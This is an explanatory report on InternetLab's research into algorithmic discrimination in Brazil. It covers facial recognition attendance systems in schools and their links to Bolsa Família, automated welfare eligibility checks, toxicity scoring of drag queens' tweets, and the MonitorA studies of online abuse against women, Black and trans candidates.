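# InternetLab's research on algorithmic discrimination and its use in Brazil's AI regulation

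## What InternetLab is and how it approaches algorithmic discrimination

InternetLab is an independent research centre in São Paulo, Brazil, that studies law, digital technology and human rights. It has operated as a non-profit since 2014. Part of its research concerns algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when an automated system causes or passes on unjustifiably worse treatment or results for a group of people. Its studies cover Black people, women, LGBTQ+ people, children and the poor, and systems such as facial recognition in public schools, automated welfare and social media companies' tools for removing posts.

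Some of this research has entered the debate on Bill 2338/2023, Brazil's general AI bill, which would sort uses of AI by risk and set duties for each level. The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress.

### The organisation and its money

InternetLab calls itself a think tank that does social and legal research to inform public debate and policymaking. It also campaigns through Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of more than 50 Brazilian digital rights organisations, through AlSur, a similar group for Latin America, and by filing briefs in court cases and submissions to United Nations bodies. Its studies therefore tend to include recommendations, which a reader has to judge separately from the findings.

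The Ford Foundation and Luminate, a philanthropic organisation, provided InternetLab's institutional funding in 2025. Ford's grant record, *General support for advancing digital rights with a social justice perspective*, lists 800,000 US dollars for November 2024 to October 2028. Twelve other bodies funded particular projects in 2025, including Privacy International, a British group that campaigns against surveillance, and WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta. Google, Meta and TikTok are former funders. These funders have differing interests in InternetLab's research. The centre studies how Meta and Google treat users' posts, and it mapped facial recognition in schools with Privacy International's support. Its profile lists funders without amounts and does not link any company's money to a particular study.

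In the English edition of its report on 2022, InternetLab (2024) names five areas of work. Two of them produce most of its research on discrimination. One of these, "Privacy and Surveillance", covers how the state handles personal data in public policy and criminal investigation. In this area, InternetLab assumes that privacy need not conflict with security, economic efficiency or public transparency, and it interprets the right to privacy in light of social inequality. This approach has led it to study issues affecting the poor. InternetLab (2022) reports that its work in 2020 covered surveillance during the Covid-19 pandemic, facial recognition, and gender and privacy in access to Bolsa Família, Brazil's conditional cash transfer to poor families.

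"Inequalities and Identities" starts from race, gender, sexuality and similar divisions. In its annual report on 2023, InternetLab puts content moderation (a platform's decisions to remove, limit or keep what users post) under this heading. The two areas worked together on technology in public policy, including the school study.

The centre's objections to automated systems depend on what a system is for and whom it affects, and it does not oppose automation in general. In 2023 it sent a contribution to Colombia's Constitutional Court in the case of Esperanza Gómez Silva, an actress and model in adult entertainment who had lost an Instagram account with more than five million followers. InternetLab argued that large platforms cannot moderate their volume of posts without AI. The same year, it joined Data Privacy Brasil and Privacy International in recommending to the UN Human Rights Committee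 that Brazil keep facial recognition out of classrooms.

### How a system comes to discriminate

A system can treat a group worse even if nobody wrote a prejudiced rule into it. Most of the systems in this debate use machine learning, in which software extracts patterns from past examples and applies them to new cases. *Viés algorítmico* (Simões-Gomes, Roberto and Mendonça, 2020), a review of the academic literature, gives the example of software that learns from photographs labelled "man" or "woman". The software may pick up short hair or make-up as signs of sex, although no programmer told it to, and will then sort new faces by them.

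Discrimination can arise when training data contain too few people from some group. Roberto gives the example of credit in *Dilemas éticos em Inteligência Artificial*, a set of slides for a university course. A model's predictions are less certain for people from groups with few records. If the lender has built the model to avoid risk, it will reject more of these applicants, even when they repay as reliably as everyone else.

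A second route is through a proxy, a variable that stands in for another. In a segregated city, a postcode gives much of the same information as a column for race, so deleting that column does not take race out of the decision. Roberto's example is a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of health care software in the United States that used the cost of patients' care to estimate how much care they needed. The health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so the software underestimated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer's team estimated that this cut the number of Black patients selected for extra care by more than half.

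Systems can also make mistakes at different rates for different groups, and an average can easily hide the difference. Suppose a school enrols 900 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned pupils in a facial recognition system, software that compares an image of a face with stored images. If the system fails to recognise 1 per cent of the lighter-skinned pupils and 10 per cent of the darker-skinned pupils, there will be 9 failures in the first group and 10 in the second, 19 in all. Engineers call each failure to recognise an enrolled person a false non-match. The supplier could truthfully advertise 98.1 per cent accuracy, even though the system would be ten times as likely to fail to recognise a darker-skinned pupil as a lighter-skinned one.

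The last route to discrimination doesn't require any error. If police put cameras only in poor and mostly Black districts, they will stop residents there more often however well the cameras work, and more accurate cameras may make matters worse. Simões-Gomes and colleagues cite Marie Hicks's historical research on automated public systems in the United Kingdom, where officials built in discrimination against transgender people, often on purpose and in the name of efficiency.

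These routes overlap in real systems. Unequal error rates often result from too little data or a bad proxy. Representative data doesn't prevent discrimination by itself, because accurate data about an unequal society reflects its inequality. Roberto quotes Macduff Hughes, then head of Google's translation service, as saying that if texts describe an occupation as male 60 to 70 per cent of the time, a program may translate it as male every time. The program then exaggerates a pattern that was already in the texts.

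### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. A lender that deducts points from every woman's credit score discriminates directly. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule or system looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The health care software is an example, because the cost of care seems to be a neutral measure.

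Intent is a separate matter. An engineer who enters sex into a credit model only because it improves the predictions still treats women differently for being women. An official who wants to keep out a particular group can choose a neutral-looking rule to do so. Simões-Gomes and colleagues discuss a related distinction from the literature between "moral" bias, which rests on prejudice and aims to discriminate, and "statistical" bias, which produces unequal results for technical reasons without that aim. They accept the distinction for analysis but doubt that it holds in practice, because it assumes that technical choices involve no moral ones.

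A written rule that names a protected group can be enough to prove direct discrimination. To show indirect discrimination, a researcher usually has to compare outcomes for different groups, or at least give good reason to expect a difference.

### The 2020 review of the literature

*Viés algorítmico* has three authors, one of whom worked at InternetLab, but it is not an InternetLab publication. The article lists all three at the University of São Paulo and credits the funding to FAPESP, the state's research foundation. Enrico Roberto, however, signed his slides as a researcher at InternetLab and at Lawgorithm, another research group. The slides include a chart of 98 articles from a forthcoming paper, which matches the review. The review therefore shows how one InternetLab researcher and two university colleagues saw the field in 2020, rather than the centre's own position.

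The researchers searched journal databases in English, Spanish and Portuguese between 15 and 30 January 2020, focusing on the humanities, especially sociology. Each database returned between 300 and 10,000 results, which they sifted by hand, leaving 123 articles, 11 of them Brazilian. They recorded each article on a form with 16 headings, including the definition of bias, its causes and the proposed remedies. They also added seven Brazilian dissertations. Authors in North America, continental Europe and the United Kingdom wrote 89.4 per cent of the articles.

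To their surprise, Simões-Gomes and colleagues found no explicit definition of algorithmic bias in the international literature. Some writers used "bias" as a synonym for discrimination and others treated it as the cause of discrimination. The review sorts the causes by where in a system's life the trouble starts:

- the data that developers feed into the system;
- the construction of the model, including the choice of proxies and categories;
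- the way people interpret or use the results;
- factors outside the system, such as the structure of society.

An article could count under more than one of the four causes. Most of the 98 articles that named a cause pointed to how the model was built, and training data was the other main cause. This classification overlaps only partly with the routes described above. It leaves out unequal error rates because they are a sign of bias that any of the four causes can produce.

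Interpreting these counts, the paper argues that much of the literature looks for a culprit, such as a careless programmer or a judge with unconscious prejudices. It traces this habit to legal ideas of discrimination that centre on a person who acts with intent. Research on race relations had already shifted its focus from such individuals to the social mechanisms that reproduce inequality, whether or not anybody means them to. Searching for the person behind the bias can thus miss the inequality already in the data and the social position of the developers. The paper calls on sociologists to study both levels together.

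They are also cautious about transparency as a remedy. It came up in 53 articles, more than any other principle they counted, usually as a way to let outsiders inspect and monitor a system. But they cite two empirical studies in which the researchers argued that more transparency would not have solved the bias they had detected.

The review has clear limits, several of which its authors state. It leaves out most books and reports, including well-known ones like Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*. Ninety of the 123 articles were essays without primary data, and 84 had some other main subject. The review ranks model construction first among causes based on what scholars wrote about, so the ranking doesn't measure how often each cause operates in actual systems.

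The Brazilian part of the sample was even thinner. It included few empirical studies and no texts from the North or Northeast, and only one article considered bias that arises when an institution uses a tool. InternetLab's studies of schools and welfare deal with that stage.

### What kind of evidence the centre gathers

InternetLab works mainly with documents and testimony. For the school study, it mapped facial recognition policies that public authorities had announced, and its welfare research draws on interviews. Public records can show that an authority adopted a system, along with its declared purpose and stated safeguards, but they reveal little about how the system performs in daily use. Interviews reveal more about this and can uncover harms that officials did not record, but a few dozen interviews cannot establish how common those harms are in the whole population. Complaints are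 also unrepresentative because they come from people who knew that something had gone wrong and where to report it, which probably leaves out many of the poorest.

To study social media, InternetLab collects posts and reads platforms' rules. For one ethnographic study, it observed TikTok videos and the comments under them during the 2022 election campaign. Its observatory Ache a Regra ("Find the Rule") catalogues the policies of companies including Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube under 24 themes. In 2023 InternetLab concluded from the catalogue that the companies had no rules on climate disinformation. It is harder to learn from the text of the rules how moderators apply them. InternetLab showed 12 videos to researchers and activists in three workshops and asked whether YouTube's policies allowed each one. Participants disagreed about every video, including those the organisers had picked as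 easy.

By contrast, an auditor measuring a system's errors by group needs the system's output for many individual cases, a reliable record of the right answer in each, and each person's group. Obermeyer's team had equivalent data, so they could compare Black and white patients with the same risk score and check who was more ill. For the school gate in the earlier example, an auditor would need the log of failed matches, confirmation that each rejected child was enrolled, and the children's race. Without all three, nobody can calculate the example's figures of 1 and 10 per cent.

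Public bodies, their suppliers and the platforms hold most of this information. In 2023 InternetLab began to study the difficulties that Latin American researchers face in getting data from platforms, in a project with the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies and civil society groups. InternetLab's test of Perspective API, a Google tool that scores comments for toxicity, comes closer to an audit than its other work because the researchers could run posts through the tool and see the scores.

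An audit would not answer all of the centre's questions. Equal error rates do not show that a school had a legal basis for scanning children's faces, or that it needed to, and a contract or decree is better evidence on both points than an error log. The documentary method is weakest at establishing whether, and by how much, a particular system fails Black pupils more often than white ones. Studies from elsewhere can make such a disparity plausible in Brazil, but they do not measure the Brazilian system.

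Roberto proposed in the course slides that institutions should supply the missing figures. They would have to test systems in advance with the affected population in mind, and regularly publish where they use each system, how many decisions affecting fundamental rights rely on it, and the percentage of affected people in each race, gender and ethnic group. Brazil's General Data Protection Law (LGPD, Law 13.709 of 2018) already lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing. Roberto argued that such individual rights need a collective counterpart, because an applicant who is refused cannot tell whether others from the same group are getting the same answer.

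## Public records and interviews: facial recognition in schools and automated welfare

States and municipalities run most of Brazil's public schools, so facial recognition entered classrooms through many separate local contracts. Tavares, Simão and colleagues (2023) mapped some of these projects for InternetLab in *Surveillance technologies and education*. InternetLab had earlier helped design a wider survey by Al Sur, the Latin American consortium to which it belongs. That survey collected information on facial recognition in nine countries in April and May 2021, focusing on the companies that supplied the technology and their relations with governments. The school study looks more closely at the authorities that bought the technology and what they checked before buying it.

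### How the researchers found 15 cases

Tavares and colleagues searched Google, Yahoo and Bing for terms such as "facial biometrics" and "public school", and read the first four pages of results. They ran the same searches on large news sites. They found 15 cases: the state of Tocantins and 14 municipalities, with at least one in each of Brazil's five regions.

They then sent requests under the Access to Information Law, which lets anyone ask public bodies for records. They asked about each project's stage, contract, data protection and prior risk studies, and about the system's accuracy and errors. The researchers also interviewed officials and specialists in education, digital rights and children's rights.

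This kind of search finds projects that somebody announced or contested, and can easily miss others. The researchers call their work a first, non-exhaustive analysis. Their 15 cases do not include the southern state of Paraná, which later became the best-documented case in the country. Yet its education department already had an impact report on automated attendance dated January 2021, according to Brazil's data protection agency (ANPD, 2026).

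| Stage of the project | Places |
|---|---|
| Discontinued | Potirendaba, Rio de Janeiro, Fortaleza, Santos, Porto Alegre |
| Testing or first schools | Tocantins, Xaxim, Morrinhos |
| Fully running | Betim, Goiânia, Jaboatão dos Guararapes |
| Unclear | Angra dos Reis, Águas Lindas, Itanhaém, Mata de São João |

The three full systems covered 69 schools in Betim, 125 in Jaboatão and 336 in Goiânia, where technicians still had to connect the software to the school management system. Xaxim had facial recognition in one school and Morrinhos in two. Contract values ranged from 55,680 reais in Xaxim to about 19 million in Tocantins, which planned to cover every state school.

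Some of the discontinued projects had hardly begun. Rio de Janeiro's Court of Auditors suspended a tender for 368 devices because the city had not justified the purchase. Santos ran tests but never signed a contract. Fortaleza stopped before completing a tender worth about 21 million reais, after two civil society groups, Cedeca and Intervozes, objected that the city had no impact report and no analysis of possible discrimination. Potirendaba used the technology from 2015 until 2017, when a new administration objected to keeping the data in a supplier's cloud. In Porto Alegre, officials could find no information about the project after a change of government. No authority said it stopped because the software recognised children poorly.

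### Accuracy and the missing studies

No authority reported having studied the effects on human rights or the potential for discrimination. Officials in Jaboatão said they had done no such study because "there is no possibility of violation of human rights". Tocantins had done a preliminary technical study, but it examined compatibility with the LGPD, the data protection law. Some authorities answered few questions or none, so the finding is less certain for them.

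Jaboatão also claimed 100 per cent accuracy. Xaxim told the researchers that its system had marked pupils absent on days when they were in school. The two municipalities had different suppliers, so Xaxim's errors don't directly disprove Jaboatão's figure. To trust that figure, though, a reader would need to know how many checks Jaboatão counted and how it looked for mistakes. Jaboatão also gave inconsistent answers about how it used the system. It said that it used it only for attendance, and then that people who did not belong to a school had been unable to get in.

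To counter the claim of perfect accuracy, Tavares and colleagues cite a 2012 paper by Brendan Klare and others as evidence that facial recognition works less well for Black women than for white men. That paper predates the schools' contracts, so InternetLab's study shows that authorities neglected a known risk. It does not show how often the systems failed Black pupils or girls, because InternetLab did not measure errors by race or gender in any school.

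Six municipalities and Tocantins said they placed cameras at a height suitable for wheelchair users, and Morrinhos had teachers accompany autistic pupils to the camera. These measures help children reach the device, but they don't show whether the software recognises all children equally well.

One background figure in the study is wrong. The researchers write that 80 per cent of US schools had "artificial intelligence cameras" in 2017, up from 19 per cent in the early 2000s. The US government publication they cite, *Indicators of School Crime and Safety*, counts schools with security cameras, with or without AI. The mistake exaggerates the evidence for AI surveillance in US schools but doesn't affect the Brazilian cases.

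### What the authorities wanted from the cameras

Officials hoped to save teachers' time and to manage absences, meals and supplies. They also wanted to keep pupils from dropping out, since they could use a reliable register to alert the Guardianship Council, a local child protection body, and to inform decisions about social programmes. Some mentioned security, such as stopping children from leaving without permission.

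Tavares and colleagues accept these aims as legitimate but doubt that facial recognition can achieve them. They argue that children leave school because of hunger, violence, child labour or a lack of transport, which cameras do not address. They call the technology inadequate for public schools and class it as surveillance rather than educational technology. For school technology in general, they recommend prior impact studies, participation by teachers and students, and fuller answers to information requests.

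Their argument is stronger against the promise to reduce dropout than the promise to save time. An automatic register might save a few minutes of a lesson regardless of what causes overcrowding, and an early alert might help a social worker find a child who has stopped attending. Testing these claims would require timing lessons and comparing dropout rates before and after installation. InternetLab did neither, relying on interviews with specialists and on cases that somebody had already challenged.

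Cost was the objection that prevailed in Congress. In 2016, deputy Marcelo Aguiar proposed a bill requiring public schools to take attendance by facial recognition. The Chamber's education committee opposed it, and its rapporteur said that many school systems could not afford to build libraries or renovate toilets. He saw no legal obstacle to local authorities adopting digital attendance on their own.

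### The spread since 2023 and the order against Paraná

InternetLab studied the subject again in 2025. Privacy International's *InternetLab report reveals expansion of facial recognition in Brazillian schools* reports that seven of the 18 states that answered information requests were using the technology in their schools. Another eight states did not reply. The 2023 study had found one state using it. Some of the increase may come from the difference in method, because the earlier researchers started from web searches, which had missed Paraná.

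Cetic.br, a Brazilian centre that produces statistics on digital technology, conducted a national telephone survey of schools between August 2025 and April 2026 for *TIC Educação 2025* (2026). It found that 6 per cent of primary and secondary schools identified pupils by facial recognition (table *Escolas, por uso de sistema de identificação dos alunos por reconhecimento facial*). The share was 9 per cent among state schools, 6 per cent among private schools and 5 per cent among municipal schools. The South had the highest regional share, at 14 per cent, and Paraná probably accounts for much of it.

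In May 2023 Paraná's education secretary ordered teachers in state schools to record attendance by facial recognition. Schools took three photographs of each pupil for enrolment. Teachers then photographed the whole class, and the software identified who was present. Investigate Europe's *Blocked in Europe, deployed abroad* named Innovatrics, a Slovak company, as the developer. According to the Pulitzer Center (2026), a partner in that investigation, the system reaches more than 1,700 schools and up to a million children.

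Prosecutors sued the state in April 2025. According to Privacy International's *Prosecution asks the government of Paraná to be condemned for facial recognition*, they asked for 15 million reais in compensation and an end to the practice. ANPD had opened its own inquiry in December 2024 after a complaint. In its *Despacho Decisório nº 2/2026/SFI*, signed on 4 August 2026, the agency ordered the state to immediately stop processing pupils' biometric data for attendance.

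In the technical note behind the order, ANPD held that a secretary's resolution was not a sufficient legal basis for collecting biometric data from children on this scale. It also considered the collection unnecessary. The resolution itself let teachers take the register by hand when the internet failed, so another method was available. Sweden's data protection authority reasoned similarly in 2019, when it fined a school for using facial recognition to record attendance.

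Paraná's education department argued that the system saved teaching time but supplied no study to show this. Its impact report, not updated since January 2021, dealt mainly with leaks and unauthorised access. It left out risks such as humiliation during identification or bias linked to pupils' physical features, age or disability. ANPD found no evidence of independent tests, accuracy checks on children or ongoing monitoring for bias.

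The gaps resemble those InternetLab found elsewhere in 2023. Unlike a research centre, ANPD can compel answers, but it still did not get them all. The department repeatedly failed to hand over its record of data processing, which the agency treated as obstruction. ANPD therefore concluded only that the state had not demonstrated that the algorithm was reliable and non-discriminatory, not that the algorithm failed Black pupils more often.

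InternetLab's part in the case seems to have been small. The complaint that led to the inquiry cited a report from the Federal University of Paraná. *Paraná pode ser punido pela ANPD em meio à privatização da Celepar* (Queiroz, 2026) reports that InternetLab put the cost of the contract between Celepar, the state's technology company, and Valid, the private firm that processed the images, at about 12.1 million reais with amendments. InternetLab took this total from the prosecutors' lawsuit. Queiroz adds that ANPD has opened proceedings that could end in sanctions, and that the state has until 15 December 2026 to present its defence.

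### From the attendance register to Bolsa Família

Bolsa Família depends partly on school attendance, so when schools use facial recognition to take attendance, wrongly marking a child absent can affect the family's income. Ramiro (2026), in *Brazil's Data Protection Agency Faces Landmark Test on Kids and Facial Recognition*, points out that many public school pupils come from families likely to receive the benefit.

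The size of the danger depends on the error rate. Suppose a school has 800 pupils and its system checks each of them once a day. Each day, 600 of them each have a 1 per cent chance of going unrecognised (a false non-match), and the other 200 each have a 3 per cent chance. If everyone attends all 200 school days and nobody corrects the errors, a pupil in the larger group will be wrongly marked absent twice on average, and a pupil in the smaller group six times. Each group will have 1,200 false absences in total, so a quarter of the pupils will have half of the errors.

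Law 14.601 of 2023, which governs Bolsa Família, requires 60 per cent attendance from children aged four and five, and 75 per cent from those aged six to 17 who have not finished basic education. A pupil in the older group can miss 50 days in 200 school days, so six false absences will not endanger the benefit of a child who comes every day.

These errors matter for a child near the limit. If a pupil misses 46 days and attends the other 154, a system with a 3 per cent error rate will wrongly mark about 4.6 of the attended days as absences. That brings recorded attendance to 74.7 per cent, just under the requirement. With a 1 per cent error rate, it would be 76.2 per cent, above the requirement. Officials check attendance every two months, so a cluster of errors could also do harm that doesn't show in the annual average. A first breach normally brings a warning, not an immediate loss of money.

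Children's faces change as they grow, which could produce much larger errors. ANPD cites a 2024 study by Singh and colleagues, who compared enrolment photographs with later pictures of the same children. With the software set to accept a wrong person 0.1 per cent of the time, it recognised 98.52 per cent of children after two years, 87.24 per cent after six and 71.32 per cent after eight. At the eight-year rate, it would miss a child on nearly 29 per cent of attempts, so a pupil who came to school every day could fall below the 75 per cent attendance requirement.

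A family could lose its benefit through these attendance errors only if the school kept using the old photograph, its software performed like the software in the study, and teachers left the mistakes uncorrected. Paraná told ANPD that it stored biometric data for as long as a pupil stayed enrolled, so it is worth checking whether its schools keep using old photographs. Xaxim, Morrinhos, Goiânia and Tocantins all told InternetLab that staff would enter attendance by hand if the system failed, which protects a child only if somebody notices the failure. ANPD names wrongful effects on social assistance as a risk but does not describe a family in Paraná that lost its benefit this way.

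Bill 1.225/2026, as Ramiro describes it, would prohibit automatically linking attendance data from algorithmic systems to the granting of social benefits. It would also invalidate facial recognition records that nobody could review. The education ministry's non-binding guidelines advise schools not to use facial recognition at all.

### Privacy and refusal in welfare programmes

Besides attendance, families receiving Bolsa Família must disclose their income, which cannot exceed 218 reais per person, and show that they are keeping up with vaccinations and prenatal care. They must also register in Cadastro Único, the federal register of low-income households. Payments go preferably to the woman of the household, so this scrutiny falls mainly on mothers.

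The federal government also publishes recipients' names and payments on its Transparency Portal, where a neighbour, an employer or a former partner can look them up. This exposes women more often than men, even though the publication rule doesn't mention sex. In a 2021 study, Mariana Valente, Natália Neris and Nathalie Fragoso used interviews and complaints to examine the privacy of women in the programme. The problem they addressed can arise from an accurate public list, without any faulty prediction.

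Automated checks had a more direct role in Auxílio Emergencial, the emergency cash benefit Brazil created in April 2020 in response to the Covid-19 pandemic. InternetLab studied the program in a 2022 report.

People already in Cadastro Único did not have to apply. Everyone else had to apply through a website or app run by Caixa, a state bank, and needed a taxpayer number and a mobile phone.

Dataprev, a state technology company, then compared the applicant's details with federal records of jobs, pensions and other benefits. Under Law 13.982 of 2020, applicants generally had to be adults without a formal job, with a family income of no more than half the minimum wage per person or three minimum wages in total. If an employer had never closed an old employment record, an unemployed applicant could appear employed and be refused. Applicants could seek help from the Federal Public Defender's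 Office or contest the decision online, where those who had struggled with the app often met the same obstacle again.

The eligibility tests were fixed rules written into law. Software doesn't need machine learning to refuse everyone with an open employment record, but it can still exclude poor people at a higher rate if their records are more often out of date. Counting refusals would not give the number of people wrongly excluded, because many refusals were correct and people without a phone, an internet connection or a valid taxpayer number may never have managed to apply.

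## Collected posts and platform rules: women, Black and LGBTQ+ users

Social media companies use software to help decide which posts to remove. This software can remove marginalised users' harmless posts (a false positive) or leave up abuse aimed at them (a false negative). It often gives each post a score, and the company chooses the score above which it will act. A lower cut-off catches more abuse but also more harmless speech. The same group can suffer both errors. For example, the software may remove a greeting between gay friends because it contains words that strangers use as insults, but miss a post that humiliates a trans woman by calling her "he".

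### Harmless posts with high toxicity scores

In 2019, Thiago Dias Oliva, Dennys Antonialli and Alessandra Gomes produced InternetLab's best-known evidence on the first error by running drag queens' English-language tweets through Google's Perspective API. Some of the drag queens' accounts had higher average toxicity scores than white supremacists' accounts, partly because words like "gay" raised the score regardless of context. Google has announced that it will end the service after 2026.

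Because the researchers had scores and no record of deletions, they showed a risk of wrongful removal but did not count actual removals. InternetLab's later work on trans politicians concerns the opposite error, abuse that stays online.

### How MonitorA selects and labels comments

That work is part of MonitorA, an observatory of online abuse against political candidates. InternetLab started it in 2020 with AzMina, a women's rights institute that publishes a digital magazine. Núcleo Jornalismo, a news site that covers social media, joined for the 2022 general election. Ângela Amin, who steered the bill on political violence against women through the Chamber of Deputies, cited data from the first edition when she recommended approval.

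In *MonitorA 2022*, Araújo, Libório and colleagues (2023) followed 174 women and a control group of 24 men. (Their introduction gives 198 women, but that is the total for both sexes.) They aimed for half of the women they followed in the races for each type of office to be Black. They collected about 2.8 million posts and comments, 60 per cent of them from Twitter and the rest from Instagram, YouTube and Facebook.

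Software first picked out comments containing any of 183 potentially offensive words and expressions. People then read samples of these comments and labelled the hostile ones as insults or attacks. An insult, such as "liar" or "incompetent", is harsh language that voters use against all kinds of politicians. An attack portrays the candidate as inferior, often on the basis of sex, race, sexuality or disability. For example, "you are a shame" counted as an insult, while "you are a shame to women" counted as an attack. The team thinks platforms should remove attacks but not necessarily insults, because voters must be able to criticise politicians.

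The nine coders labelled the first 100 posts together and wrote a guide, but they kept reclassifying terms throughout the project. The method section gives no rate of agreement between coders, so it is hard to know whether another team would have reached the same totals.

### Gender and race in the 2022 edition

In the first week of the campaign, MonitorA counted 518 uses of terms such as "crazy", "hysterical" and "unhinged" to describe women candidates, as Belin (2022) reported for AzMina. The phrase "you are a shame" appeared in 1,050 tweets about the presidential candidates Simone Tebet and Soraya Thronicke.

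To study abuse of men, the team examined eight candidates for federal deputy in São Paulo. Commenters attacked them for belonging to a minority, not for being men. They mocked Kim Kataguiri's Japanese descent and called Fernando Holiday, a Black politician, a disgrace to Black people because of his political positions. In 2020, the observatory had found commenters comparing Benedita da Silva, a Black woman running for mayor of Rio de Janeiro, to animals. Even some of her supporters denied that she was Black.

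These cases show what racist abuse looked like, but they can't be used to compare rates of abuse against Black and white candidates. Comparing women with men is also difficult. The sample had seven times as many women as men, and the team left out Lula and Bolsonaro, the two leading presidential candidates, because it could not process so many comments. The word list came from research on sexist hate speech, so it was probably better at finding abuse of women than abuse of men. The 2022 data therefore support the claim that women and men faced different kinds of abuse better than any claim about how much they faced.

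### What a word list catches and misses

The part on trans candidates is the most relevant to automated moderation. Brazil had 78 trans candidates in 2022, and MonitorA followed 11 of them. The software picked out 6,000 of 62,000 tweets as containing a potentially offensive term. The researchers read a random sample of 1,000 of these and judged only 82 to be offensive, most often because they were transphobic.

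A platform that deleted every tweet in that sample would have removed about 11 inoffensive tweets for each offensive one. The list also missed abuse. Araújo and colleagues point out that calling a trans woman "he", or posting a photograph from before her transition, can be an attack without an offensive word. Applying the 8.2 per cent rate to all 6,000 tweets gives about 490 offensive ones, but this estimate leaves out any abuse in the other 56,000.

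On TikTok, the researcher Lux Ferreira found few openly violent comments but many videos edited to humiliate women. One showed Lourdes Melo, a candidate for governor of Piauí, saying in a debate that public servants lived under the governor's whip. Someone had added the sound of a whip and sped up other parts of her speech. Software that analyzes only the words would not detect these edits.

The team concludes that moderators and their tools need to take more account of context. The examples make this plausible, but they test MonitorA's own word list. The researchers could not examine the platforms' software, which may work differently.

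The researchers found comments that platforms had apparently failed to remove. Twitter users repeatedly called Lula's wife, Janja da Silva, a "macumbeira", used here as a hostile term for a follower of Afro-Brazilian religions. Twitter and Instagram both prohibited hate speech based on religion, yet such comments were still visible when MonitorA collected them. Outsiders cannot tell whether software or a person had reviewed the comments and left them up, or whether they had not been reviewed at all. The researchers also could not see what the platforms had already deleted, or what candidates' staff had removed from the candidates' Instagram pages.

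MonitorA therefore measures abuse by people and can identify some of what moderation missed, but it cannot show whether automated moderation missed a larger share of the attacks on some groups than on others.

### The 2024 edition

By the 2024 municipal elections, the team had lost most of its data sources. X, formerly Twitter, charged high prices for data, and TikTok offered its research interface only to researchers in the United States and Europe. Meta had closed CrowdTangle, and the team could not access its replacement. Araújo, Branco and colleagues (2025) therefore relied mainly on YouTube comments on mayoral debates for *MonitorA*, adding smaller samples from Telegram and Bluesky. They warn against comparing the results with those from earlier years.

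A linguist expanded the word list to 256 entries and added terms aimed at men. Of about 1.39 million YouTube comments, 136,342 contained a listed term. Six Black women then classified comments from three rounds of debates.

| Debates | Comments analysed | Offensive comments by gender of target |
|---|---|---|
| Six state capitals, first round | 4,759 | 51.1% at women, who were 44.4% of the candidates |
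| 25 other cities, first round | 5,988 | 44% at women, 23.6% at men |
| Runoffs | 6,673 | 68.2% at women, 31.7% at men |

Across the six capitals, the eight female candidates received on average at least 30 per cent more offensive comments than the ten male candidates. A few well-known candidates strongly influence these figures. São Paulo accounted for almost half of the comments, and Tabata Amaral received nearly half of the offensive ones there.

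The more dramatic runoff figure, 68.2 per cent, doesn't show how much more abuse each woman received, because women's share of the candidates in these debates is missing. The researchers had chosen towns where a woman was standing, and both runoff candidates in Campo Grande were women. The type of abuse also differed, with misogyny making up 36.1 per cent of attacks on women in the runoffs and homophobia making up 23.1 per cent of attacks on men.

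In Belo Horizonte, 84.6 per cent of the attacks during one debate targeted Duda Salabert, a trans woman, and most were transphobic. Commenters cited her marriage to a woman, their daughter and her support for a football club as proof that she was a man. The report also gives 84.6 per cent as her share of all 69 offensive comments, which cannot be exact because no whole number of comments out of 69 produces it. Both percentages are based on a small number of comments.

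The 2024 edition could not analyse race in any depth because most Black candidates ran for city councils, while the debates featured candidates for mayor. Araújo and colleagues stress that the lack of data does not mean there were no racist attacks. MonitorA's evidence on race still comes largely from the 2020 and 2022 case studies.

The report covers sexual images made with AI only as individual cases. It cites press coverage of a council candidate in Rio who said somebody had used AI to make a pornographic image of her. One specialist the team interviewed called deepfakes and other manipulated images a recurrent way of discrediting women candidates. MonitorA was poorly suited to measuring the problem because its main material was written comments and its word list did not cover memes or emojis.

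Partners at the Federal University of Bahia used AI to process 574 offensive Telegram messages about women candidates. They ran the messages through Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that flags harmful text, and used an OpenAI model to correct the results. They used both models as research aids, not to test any platform's moderation.

### Meta's change of policy and the missing error rates

Early in 2025 Meta stopped using AI to search for most kinds of prohibited content. It kept the automatic search for illegal and very serious material, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. For less serious violations, which Araújo and colleagues take to include gender-based abuse, it now waits for a user to complain. Meta also loosened its rules on hateful speech, for example by allowing users to call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation.

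Fewer automatic searches should mean fewer wrongful deletions, which might help people like the drag queens in the 2019 study. However, people targeted by abuse also have to find more of it themselves. The researchers expect harmful posts to stay up longer, but they could not measure this because their data came from 2024 and did not include Facebook or Instagram.

They ask platforms to publish how often automated moderation wrongly removes posts and how often it misses violations, with breakdowns that take gender into account. They also ask for the number of Portuguese-speaking moderators working on Brazil and the number of posts that platforms restore on appeal. Error rates by race and sexuality would be useful too, but platforms often don't know these characteristics, and collecting them would create a privacy risk.

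### Accounts that get extra review

Platforms can also treat users unequally by following a different procedure for some of them. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Brito Cruz and Jost, 2023) opens with the case of the footballer Neymar. In 2019, while responding publicly to a rape accusation, he posted nude images of a woman on Facebook and Instagram without her consent. Meta's rules banned such images, but Neymar was on a list of prominent users, and the post stayed up for more than a day.

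InternetLab's full study, *Iguais perante as plataformas* ("Equal before the platforms"; Brito Cruz, Lana and Jost, 2023), calls this practice "layered moderation", in which a platform keeps lists of users whose posts it reviews outside the regular process. Meta may remove an ordinary user's post as soon as software or a moderator finds a violation. Under cross-check, Meta's version of layered moderation, a listed user's post goes to further reviewers first and normally stays online in the meantime. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, reported in 2022 that this further review took more than five days on average.

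People on the list, often celebrities, politicians or business partners, gain protection against wrongful removal of their posts. Deleting those posts would embarrass the company or cost it money. When a listed user's post harms someone, that person suffers from the delay in removing it, as the woman in Neymar's post did. Posts by users who are not on the list go through a faster, more error-prone process.

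This could be indirect discrimination if the list's criteria favour groups that already have more fame and money. To establish that, researchers would need to know who is on the list and how often Meta reverses decisions about listed and unlisted users.

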